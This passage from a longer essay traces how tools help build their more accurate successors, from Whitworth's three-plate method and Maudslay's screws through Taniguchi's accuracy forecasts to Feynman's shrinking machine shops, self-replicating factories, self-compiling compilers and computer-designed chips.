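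Giving one plate of each pair a quarter turn reveals the twist, because high corners then meet high corners and the plates rock. The height of the twist at a point x across and y up from the centre is kxy, where k is the strength of the twist. Turning one plate over to face the other swaps left and right, which changes x to −x and reverses the sign of the height, so the errors cancel. A quarter turn reverses the sign again, so the errors add up to 2kxy. A half turn doesn't reveal the twist, because it changes the sign of both x and y and leaves xy unchanged. Sliding one plate across the other doesn't reveal it either, because the upper plate tilts slightly and still fits.

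A more complicated saddle can pass the quarter-turn test too, although Ash looked for one and came to believe that none exists. A surface with the height kxy(x² − y²) has eight sectors around its centre, alternately high and low. It looks the same after a quarter turn, and its high and low sectors trade places when left and right are swapped, so three such plates pass every test described so far. An eighth of a turn reveals the error, and so does sliding, which workers do anyway when they rub the plates together. Each kind of comparison rules out some shapes and misses others, so what a fit proves depends on the positions in which the plates have been compared.

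### Maudslay or Whitworth?

Whitworth presented the method as his own discovery. In the 1820s he was a young workman at the London works of the machine builder Henry Maudslay. By his account, the best flat surfaces of the day were planed and then ground, and "they were never true". He gave up grinding, coated one surface with colour, rubbed another over it, and scraped away the spots where the colour came off. Then he realised that two surfaces could match if one was domed and the other hollow, so he added a third. According to an 1888 obituary reprinted by Grace's Guide, he did this quietly at his lodgings after the man at the next bench had told him that he knew nothing about it.

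James Nasmyth, another of Maudslay's men, gave a different account. In a chapter of his autobiography hosted on the metalworking site anvilfire, he recalled that Maudslay kept standard flat plates on the benches for his men to test their work against. The workshop made the plates three at a time, rubbed each against the others, and finished them with steel scrapers. Nasmyth believed the method was "a very old mechanical 'dodge'" and credited neither Whitworth nor Maudslay with the idea.

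The dates leave open the possibility that Nasmyth saw plates that owed something to Whitworth. *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age* (Cantrell and Cookson, 2002) puts Whitworth at Maudslay's around 1826 and Nasmyth there from 1829. Nasmyth was also writing some fifty years later, and Cookson's introduction to the book lists him among the engineers who played down their colleagues' work, in his case Whitworth's.

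But sources with less reason to slight Whitworth also suggest that the method was older. Holtzapffel, whose firm had once employed him, called the three-plate routine "somewhat familiar to mechanicians". An admiring obituary in the journal *Engineering* in 1887 conceded that others had proposed the true plane before him. The Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* also describes Whitworth as "following Maudslay" in matching plates in threes. The three-plate method therefore probably predates Whitworth, and its inventor is unknown. He has a stronger claim to have replaced grinding with scraping, though Nasmyth's account leaves some doubt about that too. He has a better claim than anyone else to have persuaded engineers that they needed flat surfaces.

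### Averaging two screws

Flat guides make a cutter move in a straight line, but they don't control how far it moves for each turn of the lead screw. One possible remedy is to use two lead screws, one on each side, with the cutter on a carriage between them. If the carriage can give a little, the cutter goes to the average of the two positions. When one screw is 40 micrometres ahead of where it should be and the other is 20 behind, the cutter is 10 ahead, and the screw it cuts has the error

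e₃ = (e₁ + e₂)/2.

If the errors of the two lead screws are independent and of the same typical size, the new screw's error is typically smaller by a factor of √2, or about 29 percent. The improvement stops after one generation. If two new screws are cut from the same parents and put in the machine, both have the same error, e₃, so their average error is also e₃.

Replacing one screw at a time is no better. With the right gears, a workshop could always replace the older of the two lead screws with the newest one. The errors would settle at one-third of e₁ plus two-thirds of e₂, which is typically a little worse than the plain average. Averaging reduces the error only as long as it brings in errors that are independent of those already included. A workshop that began with four independently made screws could halve the typical error by averaging them, but it would need 10,000 to reduce the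 error a hundredfold.

Different errors are easier to get from other parts of the same screw. In a forum discussion about precision manufacturing, NooneAtAll3, mikewarot and mitthrowaway2 discuss how to use them. Suppose that both lead screws have a pitch that is slightly too fine at the left end and grows steadily until it is too coarse at the right end. If the operator turns one screw end for end, its coarse part lies opposite the other's fine part, and the two errors cancel everywhere. Turning the screw doesn't cancel errors that are symmetrical about the middle, but the operator can also start one screw further along its thread than the other. If the pitch rises and falls in a wave every ten threads, for example, an offset of five threads lines up the coarsest points of one screw with the finest points of the other. Repeating this with many offsets brings the pitch at every point closer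 to the screw's mean pitch.

The mean pitch never improves. If the threads on both screws should be 1 mm apart but are really 1.001 mm apart, then every average is 1.001 mm too, and a screw with 300 threads ends up 0.3 mm too long. Perfectly even threads can still have this error, so only a comparison with a length standard will show it.

#### Did Leonardo build one?

Leonardo da Vinci drew a machine with two lead screws, and modern enthusiasts sometimes say it can improve itself this way. Hackaday's *A DaVinci Screw-Cutting Machine* (2024) reports on a modern reconstruction. A reader wrote in the comments that the machine will make screws more accurate than its own because "errors will average out".

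There is no evidence that Leonardo meant his screw-cutting machine to improve accuracy. According to the Science Museum Group's *Model of screw-cutting machine*, the drawing is in a manuscript of 1488–89. A crank turns both lead screws and the blank between them, and interchangeable gears let the operator cut different pitches. The museum mentions no gain in accuracy. It also notes that Leonardo drew all three screws with left-hand threads, although the machine would cut a thread of the opposite hand to its lead screws. The museum infers from this that he was jotting down a new idea rather than copying a real machine.

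The historian Jim Bennett (2015) writes in *The Science Museum and the Leonardo da Vinci Quincentenary Exhibition of 1952* that there is no evidence that Leonardo ever made a model of any of his machines or had one made, and that his drawings leave out so much that every modern model is partly the work of its builder. The arithmetic of averaging applies to a machine of this type if its carriage has enough give, but that is not evidence that anyone in the fifteenth century used one to make better screws.

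#### A screw without a parent

Maudslay's own solution was to cut a screw without a lead screw, so there were no errors in an existing thread to copy. His machine, which Nasmyth helped him modify in 1829, pressed a hard steel knife-edge at a slight angle into a turning bar of soft steel or brass. The angle made the knife-edge travel along the bar, leaving a spiral groove that a second tool then deepened. The groove's pitch equals the circumference of the bar multiplied by the tangent of the angle.

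Maudslay made the lead screw for his lathe by this method, then used the lathe to cut a screw five feet long with fifty threads to the inch. Its nut was a foot long and had 600 threads. A nut that long also averages out some of the error in the threads. If the threads' errors were independent, 600 threads together would position the nut about 24 times more accurately than one could. The gain is smaller in practice because neighbouring threads tend to share the same error.

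Nasmyth used the long screw to illustrate the lathe's "complete accuracy". The screw is good evidence that the pitch was even, because an uneven screw would jam in such a long nut, but not that the pitch was the right size. With Maudslay's knife-edge, for example, a bar one part in a thousand too thick gives a pitch one part in a thousand too coarse along the whole screw.

The right size has to come from somewhere else, because the length of a yard is a human convention that geometry can't reveal. Even a bad standard can work if everyone uses the same one. Wonders of World Engineering describes the standard yard of Queen Elizabeth I, which had been broken in two and mended with a joint that the astronomer Francis Baily compared in 1834 to a loose pair of tongs. Copies of it still went out across Europe and America, certified as true.

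### Dividing a circle

Angles, unlike lengths, have a built-in standard, because the parts of a circle add up to 360 degrees however badly someone divides it.

Suppose an instrument maker wants to divide a circle into twelve equal parts. He sets a pair of dividers to roughly 30 degrees and steps them round the circle. If the twelfth step overshoots the starting point by 0.6 degrees, each step is 0.05 degrees too large, and he can close the dividers by that amount and try again. Because the error adds up over twelve steps, if he can see an overshoot of 0.06 degrees, he can detect an error in the dividers as small as 0.005 degrees.

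With the same rule, one set of comparisons can reveal the errors of both an unevenly divided circle and the gauge used to check it. Suppose a circle has four parts that should each be 90 degrees, and someone compares each part with a gauge whose exact angle is unknown. The parts differ from the gauge by +2, −1, +4 and −1 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). Together they equal four times the gauge's angle plus 4 minutes, and they must also equal 360 degrees. The gauge is therefore one minute short of 90 degrees, and the errors of the four parts are +1, −2, +3 and −2 minutes.

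Nothing similar works for a ruler. A line doesn't close on itself, so its parts don't have to add up to a fixed total unless someone supplies one from outside.

### Self-calibration

The three plates, the quarter turn and the closing circle are all ways of measuring a part accurately without comparing it with an object that somebody else has calibrated. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys such methods. A tutorial from the precision engineers' society ASPE covers them for flatness, straightness, squareness, level, angles and length scales. According to the tutorial, most need only simple algebra and trigonometry. For a length scale, they can show whether the divisions are even, but not whether the unit is right.

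Many of these methods depend on reversal. Cutting Tool Engineering gives the example of a machine whose two directions of motion should be at right angles. An engineer checks them against a granite square, but if the reading is off, either the machine or the way the square sits could be at fault. So the engineer flips the square over and measures again. The machine's error, m, stays the same and the square's error, s, changes sign. If the first reading is m + s = 7 and the second is m − s = 3, the machine's error is half the sum, 5, and the square's is half the difference, 2. Similarly, the quarter turn reverses the direction of a twist in a plate, and turning a screw end for end makes a steadily growing pitch a steadily shrinking one.

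Reversal does not remove random error, and it works only if nothing else changes between the two readings. If the machine warms up and its error drifts from 5 to 6, the second reading will be 4 instead of 3 and the calculation will give 5.5. A machine that doesn't repeat can't be calibrated against itself, however good it is on average, which is why NIST's researchers cared so much about repeatability.

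### Where the accuracy came from

A scraper is a strip of hard steel with a sharp edge. It has no slides, screw or flat face, yet a skilled worker can use it to make a flatter surface than the planing machine that prepared the metal. The surface's accuracy must therefore have come from outside the tool. It came from a rule of geometry, a comparison sensitive enough to show where a plate departed from that rule, and a person who could remove a very small amount of metal in the right place.

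The comparison has to be sensitive, but it doesn't have to give a correct number. A film of colour shows where two plates touch without anyone measuring how far apart they are elsewhere. Whitworth used touch in the same way. According to the 1888 obituary, a child can feel which of two cylinders fits more loosely into a hole when they differ by a five-thousandth of an inch, far less than the eye can see. His measuring machine held a steel bar between two flat parallel faces, one of which moved on a screw with twenty threads to the inch. The screw's wheel had 500 divisions, so turning it by one division moved the face a ten-thousandth of an inch, which was enough to make the bar drop. An error in the screw would affect the size the operator read off the wheel, but not his ability to tell whether two bars were the same.

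Correcting the surface was slow, skilled work. Holtzapffel advised putting up a paper screen, with a candle behind it at night, because the glare of the bright metal hid the little patches of colour. The worker also had to decide which high spots to remove and when to stop.

The parent tool's accuracy affected how much work was needed, but did not limit how accurate the result could be. Without a planing machine, Holtzapffel's worker had to chip and file the rough castings by hand before he could begin to scrape. A better planing machine left him less to correct, and his flat plates helped to make better planing machines, so each improved the other. Von Neumann's simple machines could build only simpler ones. Machine tools avoided a similar decline because people did more than copy them. They also checked each generation against a reference that did not inherit its faults.

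Most workshops rarely went through the whole process. Holtzapffel told his readers to lock away one of the three finished plates and use it only to make or correct others, because copying a good standard is much easier than creating one.

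## How far did machining accuracy improve, and what slowed it?

In the 1760s James Watt designed a steam engine that wasted much less fuel than earlier ones, but for years nobody could make him a good enough cylinder. Steam leaked past the piston wherever the bore was out of round. Existing boring mills carried the cutter on the end of a long pole, so the cutter followed the bumps in the rough casting and copied them into the finished bore. In 1775 the English ironmaster John Wilkinson mounted the cutter on a stiff bar that ran through the cylinder and was supported at both ends. His mill could bore a cylinder 1.8 metres across to within about a millimetre, which was accurate enough for Watt's engine.

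Makers of small parts worked much more finely. Maudslay built his screw-cutting lathe around 1800 and a bench micrometer a few years later. The micrometer's wheel was marked in ten-thousandths of an inch (2.5 micrometres), and his men called it the Lord Chancellor because they treated its measurements as final. By the 1850s Whitworth had a measuring machine that could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch, about 25 nanometres. Detecting such a small difference is much easier than making a part that accurately, and no lathe of the time came close to doing so.

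Factories had the more ordinary problem of keeping thousands of parts to the same sizes. According to the history *Gauge Blocks*, a nineteenth-century gunmaker had a fixed gauge for every important dimension of every model, a second gauge to check the first for wear, and a master gauge as the reference for both. In 1896 the Swedish armourer Carl Edvard Johansson thought of replacing these with a set of about a hundred steel blocks. Stacked in different combinations, the blocks could give some 20,000 sizes in steps of a hundredth of a millimetre, each correct to about a micrometre. By the usual account, he finished the early blocks on his wife's sewing machine, which he had converted for grinding.

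The next big advance in cutting was diamond turning, in which a lathe with a very sharp diamond edge cuts soft metal to a mirror finish. *Recent Developments in Mechanical Ultraprecision Machining for Nano/Micro Device Manufacturing* dates it to between the 1950s and the 1970s, and *Review on Fabrication Technologies for Optical Mold Inserts* credits it to Bryan, an engineer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. By 1992, Livermore had a lathe that could cut mirrors more than 1.5 metres across to within about 25 nanometres of the intended shape, according to *Challenges to NIST in Dimensional Metrology* (Swyt, 1992).

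Wilkinson's cylinder and the Livermore mirrors are similar in size, so their accuracy can reasonably be compared. The error fell from a millimetre to 25 nanometres, a factor of 40,000, in a little over two centuries. On average, accuracy improved tenfold every 47 years. But both were made on the best machines of their day, which most manufacturing did not need. Swyt wrote that in 1992 only Japanese car makers could fit a door about a metre across to within a millimetre.

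### Taniguchi's chart

In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi published a chart of the best accuracy that machines had achieved over time and extended the curves into the future. He sorted the machines into three classes. Normal machining covers ordinary lathes, milling machines and grinders. Precision machining includes diamond lathes and the grinders that finish accurately placed holes. Ultra-precision machining includes the finest grinding and polishing, and methods such as ion beams that remove or add material a few atoms at a time. Each equal step on the chart's vertical scale is a tenfold change, so improvement at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line.

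The table gives values in nanometres. The 1980 and 2000 columns come from Swyt, who used the same three classes. He was writing in 1992, so his values for 2000 are projections. The last column gives Taniguchi's forecasts for 2020, read from the chart in Production Machining's *Where Are You on Taniguchi's Chart?* (2009).

| Class | 1980 | 2000 (projected) | 2020 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7,500 | 1,000 | 100 |
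| Precision | 75 | 10 | about 1 |
| Ultra-precision | 5 | under 1 | 0.3 |

If the error falls from E₁ to E₂ in t years at a constant percentage rate, the time for a tenfold improvement is

t / log₁₀(E₁/E₂).

For normal and precision machining, the error falls 75-fold in forty years, so accuracy improves tenfold every 21 years. Ultra-precision machining improves only 17-fold in the same period, or tenfold every 33 years. These figures are read from a chart, and some readers put the values for about 2020 nearer 200 nanometres for normal machining and 5 nanometres for precision machining. A tenfold improvement would then take 25 years for normal machining and 34 for precision.

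*Length and Dimensional Measurements at NIST* gives a longer series, which it summarises as a tenfold improvement in accuracy about every twenty years. Its figures for normal precision machining improve more slowly than that, from about 10 micrometres between 1920 and 1940 to less than 1 micrometre from 1980 on, or only a little more than tenfold in about sixty years. The finest methods went from about 1 micrometre to between 1 and 10 nanometres over the same period, or tenfold every 20 to 30 years, which is close to the stated rate.

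In the finest work, each tenfold gain in accuracy took about 50 years from Wilkinson's millimetre to the micrometre of around 1930, and about half as long after that. The comparison is rough, because Wilkinson's part was a huge iron cylinder and the later parts were much smaller. But it suggests that the pace increased once and then held fairly steady. The steady progress also depended on new methods, since the most accurate machines on Taniguchi's chart are not improved lathes.

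### Did the forecasts come true?

Production Machining also gave figures for 2009, but it took them from Taniguchi's curves, so they cannot show whether machines kept up with those curves. Results from real machines suggest that metal-cutting machines fell behind. *Development of a High Precision Machining Center and its Motion Accuracy* (Oshita, Otsubo and colleagues, 2009) described a machine that could move in even steps of 10 nanometres, but the lens mould it cut was out of round by 530 nanometres. A straight line between the table's values for 1980 and 2020 gives about 330 nanometres for normal machining in 2009, so this machine was only four or five years behind.

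More ordinary machines are further behind Taniguchi's forecasts. He forecast that normal machining would be accurate to a tenth of a micrometre in 2020, but the Japanese engineer Kakinuma writes in *The Mother Machine* that good machine tools position their moving parts to within a micrometre and make parts accurate to a few micrometres. For the precision class, Taniguchi forecast about 1 nanometre. *Research on Deterministic Figuring of Ultra-Precision Shaft Parts* reports that the best air-bearing spindles turn with an accuracy of 15 to 25 nanometres, and a lathe can't easily cut a part rounder than the path its spindle follows.

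A 2021 review, *Estimation of Minimum Uncut Chip Thickness during Precision and Micro-Machining Processes*, gives the current limits of the three classes as 800, 8 and 0.8 nanometres. The first two are only 20 percent better than Swyt's projections for 2000. This is weak evidence that progress had almost stopped, because the repeated eights look more like agreed boundaries between classes than measurements.

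The record fits slow improvement until the early twentieth century, faster exponential improvement for most of that century, and flattening since about 2000. The flattening is the least certain part, because the recent figures mix finished parts, spindles and class boundaries.

### Heat, vibration and wear

Thermal expansion was one of the errors that Wilkinson could ignore but that became serious for his successors. A steel bar one metre long grows by about 11 micrometres for every degree Celsius it warms. Wilkinson's iron cylinder would have grown by about 20 micrometres per degree, so an error of a millimetre would have required a change of 50 degrees. To hold a metre-long steel bar to the Livermore lathe's 25 nanometres, an engineer has to keep the bar's temperature constant to about two-thousandths of a degree.

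If a steel part and a steel gauge are at the same temperature, they expand equally and the comparison stays correct. Machine builders can also use alloys and glass-ceramics that expand far less than steel. But the customer usually chooses the part's material, and cutting heats the part.

Vibration is another source of error that used to be negligible. A floor that moves a micrometre up and down ten times a second shakes too gently for most people to notice, but the movement is forty times the error allowed in the Livermore mirrors. The vibration harms the part only if the tool and the part move relative to each other, which is one reason builders mount diamond lathes on heavy granite blocks. The granite helps less against chatter, which is vibration caused by the cutting itself.

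Tools also wear. If a lathe tool wears back by 5 micrometres, the shaft comes out 10 micrometres too thick, because the tool leaves an extra 5 micrometres on each side. Wear also blunts the edge, and a blunt edge rubs over a very thin layer of metal or pushes it aside instead of cutting it. A worn tool may therefore be unable to make the last small correction. Diamond holds its edge well in copper and aluminium, so it made much smaller corrections possible on mirrors. It helped much less with steel parts, because hot iron takes up carbon from the diamond and wears it away.

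### Measurement

To control a part's size, a factory has to measure more accurately than it cuts. A common industry rule is that each measurement should be at least four times as accurate as whatever it checks, and a stricter rule sets the minimum at ten times. The factory's measuring machine has to be checked too, so a national laboratory's measurements have to be at least 16 times as accurate as the parts, or 100 times under the stricter rule.

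In the United States, that laboratory was NIST, and it could not keep up, according to Swyt's *Metrological Issues in Precision-Tolerance Manufacturing* (1993). In the 1970s the tightest tolerance in normal machining was 20 micrometres, so under the weaker rule NIST had to measure to 1.25 micrometres, and it could measure to 1. In the 1980s the tolerance fell to 7.5 micrometres and the requirement to about 0.5, but NIST could still measure only to 1. The machinery maker Caterpillar complained that it had to send its length standards to Germany for certification. Swyt had a reason to stress the gap, because he worked in the NIST division that would have received any money to close it, but Caterpillar had no such reason. *Gauge Blocks* also notes a similar gap in the nineteenth century, when machine tools developed faster than the means of measuring their work.

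Interferometry helped because it uses the wavelength of light as a ruler, and light does not wear out. But if a gauge block is too warm, an interferometer gives its expanded length. Warming the air by one degree also changes the wavelength by about one part in a million, or a micrometre over a metre. In Swyt's 1992 comparison, the German national laboratory controlled temperature to 0.01 degrees and measured to 0.1 micrometres, while NIST controlled temperature only to a degree and measured at least five times less accurately.

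### Cost

In *Precision in Machining*, Soons and Yaniv (1995) list costs for different surface finishes that rise more slowly than exponentially, though they mention that engineers often believe the cost of precision rises almost exponentially. A surface with a roughness of 25 micrometres costs 1 unit, one of 1.6 micrometres costs 6.5, and one of 0.1 micrometres costs 20. A surface 250 times smoother therefore costs 20 times as much, and each tenfold improvement multiplies the cost by about 3.5 on average.

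That is expensive, but it doesn't rule out further improvement. These costs are approximate and cover the use of existing methods, not the invention of a better one. Soons and Yaniv also warn that good data are scarce, because a factory that tightens a tolerance usually changes the design or the process at the same time.

Greater accuracy can save money. In one example, a closer fit between piston and cylinder let the maker of a model aeroplane engine leave out the piston rings, which made the whole engine cheaper. General Motors studied 50 dimensions that affect an engine's compression, then tightened the tolerances on the critical ones and relaxed others. This halved the allowed variation in compression at no extra cost. For most parts, however, such accuracy isn't worth the cost, so there is little reason to make every lathe as good as the best one.

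### Down to the atom

Atoms in iron are about a quarter of a nanometre apart. If the accuracy of ultra-precision machining had improved tenfold every 21 years from 5 nanometres in 1980, it would have reached that distance in about 2007. Improvement had to slow, and Taniguchi's forecast for 2020 was already close to that distance, at 0.3 nanometres.

One way to approach this limit is to build a part up instead of cutting it down. Around 1990, laboratories could use molecular beam epitaxy, which deposits material in layers of atoms, to make a film 10 nanometres thick to within 0.2 nanometres. This controlled only the thickness. To shape the film sideways they needed lithography, which prints a pattern with light, electrons or X-rays, and the smallest structures they could make with it were about 30 nanometres across. Lithography has no cutting edge to wear out, and chipmakers have since improved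 it greatly, but it still needs steady temperatures and makes measurement harder. In 1992 Swyt calculated that NIST would have to measure to 0.03 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between iron atoms, to support a tolerance of half a nanometre.

A surface's average roughness can be less than the width of an atom, because nearly all of the surface can be at one level with only a few atoms out of place. The mirrors in laser gyroscopes, which sense rotation, had to have an average roughness of only 0.05 nanometres. But no process can move a single point on an edge outwards by half an atom.

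Heat, wear, measurement and cost slowed improvements in the accuracy of ordinary machining long before the structure of matter could. A part accurate to 2 or 3 micrometres can still be off by about 10,000 times the spacing between atoms.

### Rosenberg and the market for accuracy

Precision is expensive, so improvements depended on customers who would pay for them. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, the economic historian Rosenberg (1963) studied how this worked in the United States. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars sold very different products, but they all had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal, which Rosenberg called technological convergence. A toolmaker that solved a problem for one industry could therefore sell the solution to the next.

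Albert Pope produced his first Columbia bicycles in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. Bicycles needed ball bearings with hardened balls that were almost perfectly round and equal in size, which only grinding could produce. Lathes developed for bicycle hubs later made locomotive crankpins. After 1900 car makers became the largest customers for machine tools, buying 25 to 30 percent of the output. Machine-tool designers also borrowed mechanisms from cars.

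Some of these gains directly improved toolmaking. The machines that made Colt revolvers used the same arrangement of working parts as the revolver. But an improvement in one part of a machine often exposed a weakness in another. At the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company, the machines became so powerful that their cutters broke down before the machines reached full power, so engineers had to redesign the cutters.

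People were needed at almost every point in the loop to notice the problem, design the new machine and persuade a factory to buy it. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, emphasises another of Rosenberg's ideas, that competing toolmakers built up a shared pool of knowledge. Workers carried much of this knowledge. Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, found that the toolmaker Brown and Sharpe trained machinists who left to set up inventive firms of their own.

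Thomson also counted patents for metalworking lathes, which rose from fewer than one a year around 1840 to 24.5 a year in 1870–71 and 91.5 a year in 1920–21. Between the last two dates, however, the number of machinists grew fifteenfold while lathe patents grew less than fourfold. This looks like diminishing returns, though inventors may have moved to newer machines such as grinders.

Factories also needed time to learn new methods. Bohn (2005), in *From Art to Science in Manufacturing*, used a study of Beretta, the Italian gunmaker. Correcting badly made parts took up 80 percent of the firm's work around 1810 and half a percent by 1987. Over that period, the firm went through six systems of production and needed about ten years to absorb each one. Whether its progress accelerated depends on whether one measures the proportional or the absolute fall in correction work. The share took fifty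 years to fall from 80 to 50 percent and only eleven to fall from 2 percent to half a percent, a fourfold reduction that saved far less work.

Most factories kept using their old machines even when better ones were on sale. According to a survey that Thomson cites, 40 percent of American metalworking equipment was at least ten years old around 1930. By Soons and Yaniv's figures, about two-thirds of American lathes were at least that old in 1989.

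## Did other technologies that help build their successors keep speeding up?

Besides machine tools, precedents for Good's loop include miniature machine shops, robot factories, compilers and computer chips. Each helped to build its own successors, or engineers hoped it would, but they differ a good deal in how much of the work people had to do.

### Feynman's shrinking machine shops

In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1960) proposed a way for large machines to make very small ones. Workers at nuclear plants already handled radioactive material with remote-controlled hands, in which electric motors repeated the operator's movements. Feynman wanted a set of hands a quarter of the usual size. An operator would use them to build a quarter-size lathe and other tools, and then a new set of hands one-sixteenth of the usual size. After six rounds, the machines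 would be about 4,000 times smaller than the originals. He also planned to make ten sets of hands in the first round and have each set make ten more in the next, so the machines would become more numerous as they shrank.

Errors could easily have ruined the scheme. Feynman considered a simpler version, in which a pantograph (a jointed frame that copies a movement at a smaller scale) makes a smaller pantograph, and so on. He rejected it because every joint is slightly loose, and the last pantograph would shake too much to be useful. In his own version, the operator stops at each size and restores the tools' accuracy by running an uneven lead screw back and forth through a nut until the thread is regular, rubbing flat plates together in threes, as Maudslay's men did, and making a new set of gauge blocks.

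The table shows how the demands change with each round. It starts from an allowed error of 10 micrometres, roughly what Feynman assumed for car parts.

| Round | Scale | Allowed error (nanometres) | Number of lathes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full size | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 2,500 | 10 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 625 | 100 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 156 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 39 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 100,000 |
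| 6 | 1/4,096 | 2.4 | 1,000,000 |

All the work of restoring accuracy only keeps the small lathe as accurate for its size as the large one. By the sixth round the allowed error is about ten atoms wide, so there is little room to continue. Feynman saw one advantage at that scale, which is that small errors no longer pass from one copy to the next. A part can be 99 or 100 atoms high but nothing in between, so a machine that gets the height right to within half a percent gets it exactly right.

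Small machines also behave differently from large ones. Feynman expected parts to stick together, oil to become too thick, and petrol engines to lose heat too fast to fire. People would therefore have to redesign much of the equipment as the machines got smaller, and he called the process "a very long and very difficult program".

Nobody seems to have carried it out. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe what engineers built instead. Feynman had offered $1,000 for a working electric motor that would fit into a cube a 64th of an inch across. William McLellan won the money 11 months later with a motor made of 13 parts, and he needed no intermediate machine shops to build it. In 1994 the Japanese company Nippondenso made an electric car less than 5 millimetres long. Its researchers put the 24 parts together by hand, with a tool that biologists use to handle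 cells, and each car cost more than a full-size luxury model. (A speck of lubricant made the mechanism seize. Feynman had suggested letting the bearings run dry.)

By then other engineers were making micromotors on silicon chips with lithography, which uses full-size equipment to make microscopic parts directly, without any machine shops in between. This made Feynman's loop unnecessary. It is also unclear how much later work owed to his talk. In *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, Toumey (2008) asks whether it influenced the important developments or whether people connected it to them only in hindsight.

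### Factories that copy themselves

In the late 1940s von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to reproduce. His design has a constructor that builds whatever its instructions describe, a copier that duplicates the instructions, and a controller that runs the two in turn. If the instructions describe all three devices, the constructor builds a new set, the copier adds a copy of the instructions, and the offspring can then do the same. Because the machine follows the instructions once and then copies them without following them, it does not have to contain a model of itself that contains another model, and so on for ever. Cells treat DNA in much the same way, although von Neumann worked this out before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

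A machine can copy itself without improving. If a factory builds one copy of itself a year and every copy does the same, there are 1,024 factories after ten years, but the newest is no better than the first. Von Neumann noted that a change in the instructions would pass to the offspring, which makes improvement possible, as in evolution. But his constructor has no way to distinguish good changes from bad ones, and all its parts must be supplied ready-made.

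According to Freitas and Merkle, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed a tool factory that could make its own essential parts, but he met "complete opposition". Between 1973 and 1976, Japan's industry ministry supported a study of unmanned manufacturing whose stated goals included "self-reproduction". The planned factory would make about 2,000 different parts with ten workers, where a conventional one needed about 750. A seven-year research programme followed, at a cost of 12 billion yen. The hope was that using robots to build robots would make them cheaper, so more factories would buy them and makers could then automate further.

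Fanuc, a Japanese maker of machine controls, opened a factory in 1981 in which robots built other robots, with nobody present for one or two of the three daily shifts. The company expected output of about $70 million in the first year with 100 staff and $300 million after five years with 200, which would have roughly doubled output per person. But the factory failed commercially, and Fanuc shut it down. It tried again in 1998 with robots that used cameras and force sensors to correct for parts lying slightly out of position. These robots can assemble copies of themselves if someone supplies the parts.

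In 2004, when Freitas and Merkle were writing, people also still supervised the machines, traced faults, and did awkward assembly jobs such as routing wires and mounting optics. Engineers had to develop and debug each automated process for its particular product, so even a factory that ran unattended overnight depended on people to improve it.

Machines that make most of their own parts cannot multiply exponentially if the supply of the remaining parts stays fixed. Suppose a machine makes 95 percent of its own parts and outside suppliers provide the other 5 percent. The suppliers' output is then enough for 20 times as many machines as it would be if they had to make every part, but if it does not grow, the number of new machines a year stays constant. At 99 percent, the same output is enough for 100 times as many machines, and growth still isn't exponential. For exponential growth, either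 the machines have to make all their own parts or the suppliers have to expand as fast as the machines do.

In 1995 Raj Reddy, a leading roboticist, said that "95% self-replicating systems" would be within technological reach in the next twenty years, which looks optimistic. The best-known attempt since then is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that began at the University of Bath in 2005. It prints many of its own plastic parts, but not its motors or electronics.

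### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own code. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the programming language Lisp in Lisp itself, ran it on an existing, slower system, and had it compile itself. Many other languages now have compilers that can compile themselves.

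Suppose programmers add a trick to a compiler so that every program it compiles runs in 20 percent less time. The old compiler translates the new one's source code without using the trick. The result, C₁, applies the trick to the programs it compiles, but was itself compiled without it, and needs 60 seconds to compile its own source code. The output, C₂, was compiled with the trick and needs only 48 seconds for the same job. When C₂ compiles the source code again, the output, C₃, also needs 48 seconds.

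In fact, C₂ and C₃ should be the same program down to the last bit. C₁ and C₂ run at different speeds but follow the same source code, S, so they give the same output for the same input:

C₂ = C₁(S) = C₂(S) = C₃.

The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, use this as a test. Their standard build compiles the compiler three times and compares the second and third results, because a difference means something has gone wrong.

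A compiler can recompile itself without anyone having to think, so people don't slow this loop down. The improvement stops because recompiling only makes the compiler faster. It doesn't produce new optimisation techniques, which still come slowly from programmers. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated, half in jest, that 36 years of work on optimisation had made compiled programs about four times faster. That is a doubling every 18 years, compared with the 18 months people were used to for hardware.

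Compilers can also inherit faults, just as lathes copy the errors of a lead screw. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to the program that checks passwords. It also recognises its own source code and adds the same behaviour to every new compiler it builds, so someone could read all the source code and find nothing wrong. David Wheeler later showed how to expose such a fault with an unrelated second compiler. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program translates that source code again. If the suspect is clean, the final program should match it exactly. The method works as long as the second compiler does not have the same fault, so here too the check depends on an independent reference.

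### Computers that design computer chips

Chip design comes closest to the loop Good had in mind, because engineers use computers to design the next computers' processors. In the early 1970s they drew the layouts largely by hand. Nobody could place a hundred billion transistors that way, and software now does most of the layout. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, points out that such programs do calculations no human could, so machines with superhuman ability at some intellectual tasks already help to build better machines. Using the writer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, he notes that the result has been continued growth rather than an abrupt explosion.

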